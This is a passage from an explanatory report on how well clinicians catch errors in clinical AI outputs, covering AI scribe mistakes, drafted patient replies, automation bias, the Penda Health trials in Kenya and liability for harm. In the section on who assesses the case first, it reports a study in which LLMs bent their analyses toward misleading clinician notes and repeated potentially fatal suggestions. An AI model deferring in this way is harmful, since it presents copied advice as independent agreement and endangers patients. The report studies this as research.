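Averaging the rows would be meaningless because the tasks, errors and definitions of success differ. But in each of the four tests, reviewers let through more than a small share of the errors, and at least some groups let through most of them. These tests don't support a hospital's assumption that its clinicians will catch 90% of wrong outputs.

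*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial in real care, compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A computer classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers take this as evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong, because accepting an occasional false statement would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

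Most other reports from practice count only the errors that someone found. Avant, an Australian insurer of doctors, has published examples that its members reported. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* mentions a note describing a neurological examination that never took place, and another recording that an oral contraceptive prescription was for a male patient. Doctors caught both errors, but almost anyone who read the second would notice it was wrong. The reports can't show how often doctors catch plausible errors.

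### The letter about mushrooms

After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. It said that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. ABC News reported the case in August, and jmason.ie's *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (2026) quotes the passage.

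The claim was false, and Green feared the record could damage her workers' compensation case. She had agreed to an AI scribe at her first urology appointment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Medical personnel* page, the urologist apologised, corrected the letter and said the error appeared to have arisen during dictation or transcription. The scribe may have transcribed a word incorrectly, but the urologist's explanation doesn't establish that it was responsible.

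The review before sending did not catch the sentence, whatever produced it. The sentence would have been easy to miss because it gave a reason for a real symptom and so looked like part of the specialist's reasoning. The family doctor had not been at the appointment and had little reason to doubt a colleague's letter. Green was the only reader who knew at once that the sentence was wrong, and she did not see it until after the operation.

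British patients have found errors in the same way. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes examples collected by Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients. One patient's record listed demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, after a scan that had found "null demyelination", meaning none. Letting patients read their letters promptly therefore helps catch errors in facts about their own lives. Patients would be less likely to catch a wrong dose or an unsuitable drug, which few could recognise.

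### Why clinicians dismiss allergy alerts

Allergy alerts present the opposite problem, in which the software has raised a warning and the clinician decides whether to heed it. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 600,000 drug-allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals. Clinicians dismissed 83% of the alerts in 2004 and 88% in 2013. The alerts came from fixed rules rather than AI, and systems have changed since, so the current rate at any given hospital may be quite different.

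Clinicians were probably right to dismiss many of these alerts, although a rate of 88% looks reckless. In about half of the dismissals, the clinician's stated reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Nearly half of the alerts concerned opioids, which often cause nausea or itching in people who are not allergic to them. Mistaken allergy labels are also common for penicillin, though for a different reason. On the US and Australian figures given earlier, at least 95% of penicillin labels are wrong.

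Dismissing alerts is a dangerous habit because it is so often correct. A clinician who has dismissed 19 false warnings has learned that dismissing them works, and if the twentieth is real, it looks the same on the screen. Topaz and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed about three quarters of alerts even when the drug exactly matched one recorded as having caused a life-threatening reaction. Some of those records must have been wrong too, but a dismissal doesn't show whether the clinician had checked.

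Adding warnings to AI output may not improve review. Each warning takes some of the reviewer's attention, and frequent false warnings use it up.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Lack of time is the most obvious explanation. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is an average of 36 seconds to read each message and its draft reply and look up anything relevant. Some messages need only a glance, which leaves slightly longer for the difficult ones.

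More time would not solve the whole problem. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had no time limit and still followed wrong diagnoses at least a quarter of the time.

Reviewers may also miss errors because the text is fluent. Errors in handwriting or hurried dictation often look like errors, whereas an LLM writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from the scribe tests by Fox and colleagues. In a mock consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, and then changed to a wrist brace. The note recorded that the spica had been applied, and nothing in that sentence would alert a reader who did not remember the change.

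MDA National (2026), which defends Australian doctors in legal disputes, gives a subtler example in a sample note about a possible blood clot in the leg. The scribe wrote that the patient "reports calf swelling 3.5 cm larger", but the measurement came from the doctor's examination, not from the patient. A doctor skimming the note would see the right number and could easily miss that it was attributed to the wrong person.

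Researchers have less direct evidence on fluency than on the other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls fluency a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), in which clinicians rated drafted replies to 51 messages from cancer patients, offers some indirect support. Drafts from two LLM systems run by the hospital scored higher than those from the tool built into its record software, mainly on completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. Drafts can apparently become more pleasing to read faster than they become more accurate.

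Biro and colleagues attribute some of the misses to errors being rare. Most of the 18 drafts were fine, and each good draft gives a reader less reason to check the next one closely. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up the same trust with their ten correct suggestions. That may be one reason their radiologists accepted wrong advice much more readily than those who saw GPT-4's bare diagnoses, though the two tasks differed in other ways.

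A draft can also fix the reader's attention on what it contains. The ketoacidosis reply gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, and a physician could check every sentence without finding a false one. To catch the error, the physician had to set the draft aside and ask what else could explain the child's symptoms. The ranked lists had a similar effect on radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. Because they assigned the formats at random, this is the best-tested of the causes, at least for diagnosis. The next section covers whether doctors do better by forming their own view before they see the output.

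If the task is poorly designed, a reviewer can notice an error and still let it into the record. In the case of the Londoner with the invented diabetes, the false summary gave its source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City", according to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*. He had really gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The member of staff who checked the summary spotted problems but saved the wrong version. Closer reading would not have prevented this, but software that discarded the original once someone had corrected it might have.

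Finally, a reviewer may assume that someone else has checked or will check. The registration of the Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes, along with fatigue during long shifts. The researchers did not measure it, but a family doctor who receives a specialist's letter could easily make this mistake, as could a specialist who knows that the patient will get a copy.

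### What editing costs

Careful reviewers also rewrite drafts, and the time this takes determines whether a hospital gains anything from using them. Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, they built a tool that compares AI drafts with the replies clinicians would write and estimates how much editing each draft would need. They applied it to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three smaller models.

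The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. One 32-year-old woman took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The portal's AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. As with the child in Biro's test, the draft's main fault was an omission.

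*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Preum, 2026), from the same group, also singles out asking the patient questions as a weakness of the LLMs. This matters for safety as well as style, because a draft with no questions brings the doctor no new information that could show the draft is wrong.

Dartmouth's announcement suggests that physicians may take longer to edit drafts than to write their own replies, but the team has not yet timed them. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says his colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a draft that needs 75% of its content changed may take more effort than writing from scratch, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial once doctors edit less than 30%.

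Even under the favourable estimate, drafts free little time for checking. If they saved a quarter of the hour and a half physicians spend on messages, and physicians used all the saved time to read more closely, each message would get nine more seconds. If the hospital instead uses the saved time to give doctors more patients, they have no extra time for checking.

The Dartmouth team could reduce editing by 26% by training the models on how individual physicians write. That would make the tools more useful, but a low editing rate should not be used as a measure of safety. The seven to nine physicians who sent a wrong draft unedited in Biro's test had an editing rate of zero. A manager who compared drafting tools only by how little doctors changed could not tell whether the drafts were very accurate or the doctors were too tired to catch the errors.

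### Accuracy cues from other models

Software might show reviewers where to look when they cannot read everything closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians who had AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

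One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, given so that physicians would start with realistic expectations. For the second, three LLMs from different families rated each recommendation, and the physician saw their average rating as a number and as a red, amber or green light.

The group with cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three misleading cases, it amounts to about 15 points on each. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the interval also allows for a very small one. As in the earlier trial, the overall score does not show how many wrong recommendations the physicians rejected. The researchers also tested the two cues together, so we can't tell whether the general warning or the coloured light raised the score.

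Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, and the cues may be less helpful when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the light turns red for 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The doctor will see 114 red lights, of which 16 are real errors and 98 are false alarms. Reading 114 outputs carefully is much more realistic than reading 1,000. But about six out of seven red lights will be false alarms, and experience with allergy alerts suggests that doctors may eventually ignore them.

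The other four errors will carry a green or amber light. A doctor may read those outputs less carefully than if there had been no light, and the errors are likely to be the hardest to spot, because the other models missed them too. Models trained on similar text can miss the same errors, and none of them can detect a dialysis catheter that nobody has entered in the record. Accuracy cues are therefore useful for errors that another model can detect from the same information, but they protect poorly against errors caused by missing facts.

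### Does showing the reasoning help?

Many rules assume that clinicians review an output better if they can see the reasons for it. Spitzer and colleagues' results seem to support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct errors.

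Their figures support only part of that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with a bare answer (25% to 31%), so the reasoning did not help them reject more errors. With the reasoning, they accepted correct diagnoses more readily, but the model was also right slightly more often (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers included only cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

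Showing the model's reasoning prevented uncritical acceptance much better than showing the ranked list. A hospital can stop its software from displaying five ranked diagnoses at no cost. But an explanation can't be relied on to expose a mistake by itself, because an LLM usually gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

### Training, planted errors and a look at the source

The other common proposals have little or no trial evidence. Training is the most widely used. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with practice on a chatbot. Such courses are inexpensive and may help, but the physicians in both Pakistani trials had AI training, and in the first trial flawed advice still lowered scores by 14 points.

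Hospitals could also plant errors in the real review queue, much as airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons among the X-rays of real luggage. This would let a hospital measure how often reviewers catch errors, which it cannot do from its ordinary logs. Reviewers who expect tests may also read more carefully, because errors are no longer so rare. The software would have to intercept every planted error after the doctor signs, since any that got through could harm a patient.

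The main difficulty is that each doctor would see too few planted errors for a precise estimate of their catch rate. A doctor who catches 10 of 20 may have a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%, and at one planted error a week, even that estimate would take nearly five months. Pooled results for a whole department would be useful much sooner and would also be fairer, because a low rate across 30 doctors suggests a problem with the workload or the software more than with any one doctor. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in the routine review of clinical AI.

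There is the same lack of evidence for requiring doctors to open the source behind a statement in the note before signing, such as the allergy list, the laboratory result or the relevant part of the recording. Doctors could also open the source without reading it. The requirement should help most with errors that contradict something on file, such as "Continue tacrolimus" after a decision to stop it. It would have been less useful for the ketoacidosis reply, since the physicians already had the description of the child's symptoms and most still accepted the draft.

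*Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an account by the law firm Gluckstein, reports that Ontario's auditor general noted that doctors do not have to attest in the scribe software that they have verified its notes. Professional standards still require them to review the notes. A box to tick would create a clearer record of who had accepted each note, but after 150 messages a doctor is likely to tick it as automatically as she signs. The attestation could then make her easier to blame for an error without making the note safer.

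Limiting the workload would address the cause of missed errors that doctors complain about most. If a careful review takes two minutes, a clinician can review 45 messages in an hour and a half, not 150. A hospital could reserve that time for riskier replies, such as those that mention a new symptom or a change of drug, and let staff glance over appointment requests. No trial seems to have measured how much such a limit raises the catch rate. Experiments without time pressure suggest that reviewers would still miss a substantial share of errors, so hospitals would still need to remove the most dangerous ones before a clinician sees the draft.

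## Whether clinician and AI together do better than either alone

Catching more of the AI's errors may not reduce the total number of errors, because when the AI is rarely wrong, clinicians can wrongly overrule it more often than they correct it. In tests on written cases, clinicians with AI advice usually do better than clinicians without it, but they have not clearly done better than the AI alone. But written cases leave out whatever a clinician could learn at the bedside, and there is much less evidence from real care.

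### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and *w* the wrong-override rate (the share of right outputs that reviewers replace with a wrong decision). The errors that reach patients after review are the ones reviewers missed, e(1 − c), plus the ones they introduced, (1 − e)w:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

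Without review, the error rate would simply be e. Review therefore lowers it only if reviewers put right more outputs than they spoil:

e·c > (1 − e)·w

The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, at two AI error rates, when a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. All of these rates are illustrative.

| | AI wrong in 10% of outputs | AI wrong in 2% of outputs |
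|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she misses | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she adds | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 68 (6.8%) | about 30 (3.0%) |

The clinician is equally careful in both cases, but her review cuts errors by about a third when the AI is often wrong and raises them by about half when it is usually right. The more accurate AI leaves only 20 errors for her to catch and 980 correct outputs that she could wrongly change. Her review reduces total errors only when the AI's error rate is above w/(c + w), or about 3.8%, where c is the share of AI errors she corrects and w is the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes.

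This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose a missed error does five times the harm of a wrong override, as might happen if the AI occasionally recommends a dangerous drug and the reviewer's wrong overrides only substitute a slightly inferior one. At the 2% error rate, the AI's 20 errors would do 100 units of harm without review. With review, the 10 missed errors would do 50 units and the 20 new ones about 20, or about 70 in total. Review would then reduce harm even though it increases the number of errors. With these rates, it would start to help once a missed error did about twice the harm of a wrong override.

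The weights can also favour the software. With a tool like the one that flagged the thyroid nodule, wrongly dismissing a flag can delay cancer treatment, while accepting a false one may mean only an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital therefore has to set the weights separately for each task.

A hospital cannot easily get doctors to catch more of the AI's errors without also getting them to override more of its correct outputs, because a doctor who becomes more sceptical of the software will probably reject more of both. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less could therefore do harm if the AI is already more accurate than they are.

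### AI alone, clinicians alone and both

A small 2024 trial suggested that doctors might benefit little from using an AI model that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references had a median score of 76%, and those with only the references had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

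The trial took place in late 2023 and used a model that is now several generations old, so its results are best treated as historical. Researchers suggested at the time that the physicians lacked practice in prompting the model. Later trials gave physicians more help or tested other tasks. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that a 2025 trial found GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, although physicians using it took longer and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

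In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial but changed how the AI worked with the doctor (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise each proposed diagnosis. The 70 clinicians could then discuss the case with it. This time AI assistance raised scores by 7 to 10 points.

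In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool that answers questions about skin disease and shows supporting passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose for 37 of them and fell for one.

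| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

CORA's 87.5% is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. Their figures are shares of correct answers, while the other two trials graded physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, so scores can be compared only within a row. The AI alone scored highest in every row, but in Everett and colleagues' trial its lead over the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance.

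Bokov and colleagues report that meta-analyses from 2026, which combine the results of many studies, also found that clinicians with an LLM outperform clinicians without one on average. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the study design and the type of case. The studies are also at substantial risk of bias, including publication bias, where favourable results are more likely to be published.

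Written cases also favour the AI because somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. A written version of the Hart case would probably mention the dialysis catheter, and an LLM might then handle it well. The comparisons are most relevant to tasks where the reviewer works from the same text as the software, such as approving refills from a queue. They give little idea of how an AI would do alone with a patient who had just arrived by ambulance.

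### Who was right when they disagreed

Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after seeing CORA's, so their results can be used in the error-rate formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions CORA got right, a wrong-override rate of 10%. Errors therefore rose from 92 for CORA alone to 128 (17.4%) after physician review.

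In 61 of the 67 wrong overrides, the physicians had already chosen a wrong answer and did not change to CORA's correct one. In the other six, they agreed with CORA at first and then changed to a wrong answer. A hospital that wants fewer wrong overrides therefore has to help doctors recognise their own mistakes as well as the software's.

In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them and the physician in 48. The physicians could not reliably tell which answer to trust. They finished with the right answer in 141 (64%), whereas always siding with CORA would have given the right answer in 171 (78%). If they had always recognised which answer was right, the only errors left would have been the 44 questions that both got wrong, an error rate of 6%, about half of CORA's.

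CORA's citations were meant to help with that choice, with mixed results. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it and in 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer and in 23 of 25 if they did not. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

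The study also has no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers but not one of the strongest available. A more accurate model would leave reviewers with fewer errors to catch, so their corrections would be less likely to outnumber their wrong overrides unless those also fell.

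There is some evidence that doctors and AI can do better together than either does alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that combinations of the two gave the most accurate diagnoses of written cases. But a collective pools several opinions, while in clinician review one person makes the final decision. Pooling can use a doctor's knowledge even if the doctor can't always tell when the software is wrong. A hospital could apply this by sending disagreements on serious decisions to a second clinician.

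### Who should assess the case first

If a persuasive AI output draws doctors away from their own correct answers, they might do better to answer before they see it. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The difference could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most. The trial therefore does not support a general rule that clinicians should go before the AI.

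It is not strong evidence against the rule either. The AI scored 87% on these cases, so clinicians who relied on it usually benefited. Forming an independent view should matter most when the AI is wrong, and the researchers did not plant errors to test that. When the clinician went first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's input in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Answering first also gives limited protection against the AI's errors. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the correct answer.

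Letting the clinician go first can also undermine the AI's contribution. The AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently, but in a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI seemed to be building its list around the clinician's.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, posted March 2026) tested this effect directly, using 61 difficult published cases and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model analysed the case alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with misleading notes that left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis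 each time.

On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes, partly because they could copy it from the notes, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes. The drop with misleading notes was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations, but its size varied widely. GPT-4o, the oldest model mentioned in these results and the one Penda Health used in Kenya, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro in its highest reasoning setting showed no drop.

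The models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the misleading notes. Of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 in its highest setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro in its highest setting 11%. To a doctor who had made such a suggestion, the repetition would look like independent agreement.

Clinician and AI are therefore not independent checks. If each independently missed a tenth of errors, only one error in a hundred would get past both, but that calculation fails when one copies the other or both find the same cases hard. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered before seeing CORA, so they could not have copied it at that stage. If their errors had been independent of CORA's, both would have been wrong on about 27 of the 736 decisions. Both were wrong on 44, and the physicians corrected none of those after seeing CORA.

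Software could at least prevent the copying by storing the model's analysis before the clinician's notes reach the model, then revealing it after the clinician has committed to an answer. Lopez and colleagues found two other measures that helped. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored accuracy lost to misleading notes while keeping the benefit of expert ones. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5% on average. That filter takes more computing time and could also remove an unusual but correct suggestion.

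Another approach is to withhold the outputs in which the software has the least confidence and let the clinician decide those cases unaided. Bokov and colleagues cite work suggesting that medical AI becomes more reliable when it can abstain. Whether patients benefit depends on how well the clinician decides without the output. In the earlier example, the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. If 60 of those errors fall among the 200 lowest-confidence outputs, and a clinician reviewing those 200 catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs, about 33 wrong decisions remain. Withholding the outputs helps only if she would make fewer than 33 errors on the same 200 cases alone, an error rate of about 16%. Since these cases may be hard for her too, a hospital would have to measure her unaided error rate on them before withholding any outputs.

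### When the software checks the clinician

AI can also check clinicians' decisions, which is worth trying because clinicians make plenty of errors of their own. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, publishes a fictitious teaching case that illustrates common failures, with no AI involved. A 70-year-old dialysis patient with an antibiotic allergy needs an operation. A nurse practitioner records the allergy in a pre-operative note but not in the allergy section of the record. The night before surgery, a resident orders the standard antibiotic for the procedure. The next day, one nurse releases the order and another gives the drug. An anaesthesia provider notices the mistake only afterwards, and the patient later returns to hospital with a severe rash.

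Several people could have stopped the drug, but none did. A fixed check against the allergy list would also have missed the error, because the allergy was not on the list. Software that read the notes might have caught it. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why an evaluation should compare AI with clinicians as they actually work rather than with perfect ones.

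Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics described earlier, has tested software in this role. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark offers advice the clinician may choose to read. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

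Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics (the two groups in their results add up to 39,579). Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

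Those percentages imply that, without the tool, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error and 57% had a treatment error. With so many errors to find, even a mediocre check can help. At a 35% error rate, a check reduces total errors if the share of correct decisions it spoils is less than about half the share of wrong ones it fixes. The raters' standard was debatable, though, because when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether there had been an error.

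OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits the bias this could cause. But they saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of these clinicians may have documented their decisions better without treating patients differently.

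The results for patients were inconclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no follow-up data. Reviews of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

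Software checks also help only if someone acts on them. In the first weeks, red alerts went unresolved in 35–40% of visits, and the rate was about the same whether clinicians had the tool or the software hid its alerts from them. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool. One infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had issued several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had raised red alerts that the study design kept hidden.

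*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but the likely range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, included no effect.

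Experts again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with the tool. But clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 mostly sound red alerts described earlier and partly followed 573, so the tool probably helped less than it could have. Their freedom to reject advice also protected patients from the 42 alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

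AI can also help a clinician catch a problem she might have missed. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect. The catch depended on both Njeri and the AI, since only she could use the stethoscope.

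### Which tasks favour review

Clinician review is most likely to reduce errors when the AI is often wrong and the clinician has information it lacks. This is true of a doctor checking a note about a visit she has just conducted, and of a nurse who can examine the patient before acting on a sepsis alert. Review is also worth keeping when the AI is rarely wrong but its errors could kill, if reviewers catch a fair share of them. The case for review is weakest in routine tasks where the system is accurate, its mistakes are mild, and the reviewer has the same record as the system.

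How often a model must be wrong before review helps varies widely between groups of reviewers. The threshold was 3.8% for the illustrative reviewer above. At the physicians' rates in Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA would have had to be wrong in about 24% of decisions before their review reduced total errors. For the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the threshold would have been about 8% to 11%, given their rates above and assuming that every rejection led to the correct diagnosis. GPT-4 was wrong in 20% of the cases they reviewed.

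A hospital can't apply such a threshold until it knows its own catch rate and wrong-override rate. Besides reviewing every output or none, it could review only the riskier ones, or use software to check clinicians on tasks where they make many errors. Each arrangement has its own rates.

To settle the question for one task, a trial would need to compare clinicians alone, AI with clinician review, and AI alone on similar patients. The AI-only group would be ethical only where errors are mild and reversible and the software hands doubtful cases to a clinician, as Utah intends for some prescriptions. Researchers would need to interview patients independently in every group, as suggested earlier for Utah, to count errors caused by facts missing from the record. They would also decide in advance how heavily to weigh the harm from missed errors, wrong overrides and delays.

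Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones on written cases. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) needed only 35 physicians in each group to detect a 16% difference in diagnostic performance. To distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one, a trial would need about 3,800 decisions per group, or about 5,700 with the Penda trial's allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician. At a 2% error rate, 5,700 outputs would contain only 114 errors, enough to measure a 50% catch rate to within about 9 percentage points either way. Detecting differences in rare harms would take even more patients. A calculation for the Penda trial suggested that it would take more than 100,000 to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

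The software would also change in the meantime. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Stronger models had replaced GPT-4o by then. Hospitals would therefore need to keep measuring both rates after the trial and repeat the comparison whenever a new model changed them substantially.

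## Who is liable when a reviewed output harms a patient

Hospitals already use clinical AI that no trial of this kind has tested, and some of the outputs that clinicians approve will harm patients. An injured patient can seek compensation from the clinician who made the final decision, the hospital, and the company that made the software. The clinician is usually the easiest to sue, because she owed the patient a duty of care and could have rejected the output.

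Most claims rest on negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, the conduct courts expect of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances. A claim against the software company may instead rest on product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product, often even if it wasn't careless. Courts have so far decided few cases about AI in medicine, so lawyers reason mostly from older rules. Even in radiology, where AI is common, experts see few established precedents, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

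### What a patient must prove against the clinician

Suppose instead that the record of the woman with the dog bite lists a severe reaction to penicillin, and the doctor signs the LLM's proposal of amoxicillin with clavulanic acid without looking at the allergy entry. The woman has anaphylaxis, and a lack of oxygen leaves her with a lasting brain injury.

To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of care, that she suffered harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened if he had met the standard. Nobody would dispute the duty or the harm.

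To decide the standard of care, the court would hear expert doctors describe what a reasonable doctor would have done. The software's part in the decision makes little difference to that standard. A reasonable doctor checks for allergies before prescribing a penicillin, whether the idea came from a textbook, a trainee or an LLM.

A US appeal court took a similar approach in a case about an earlier kind of software. A doctor's computer program had recommended a combination of medicines for Melissa Skounakis, who wanted to lose weight. A physician called as an expert witness believed that the combination led to her death, and the parties disputed whether he also needed to be a software expert. The court decided that the witness's clinical experience was enough for him to judge the medicines, however the doctor had chosen them (Holland & Knight, 2018). A patient who sues only the clinician may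 therefore not have to explain how the software works, which makes that claim simpler and cheaper than one against the developer.

Causation is also easy to prove in the allergy case, because a doctor who had read the entry would have chosen another antibiotic. In other cases it is often much harder to prove. If the endocrinologist in the BMJ article wrongly rejected a cancer warning, her patient would have to show that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome, which is difficult because many thyroid cancers grow slowly.

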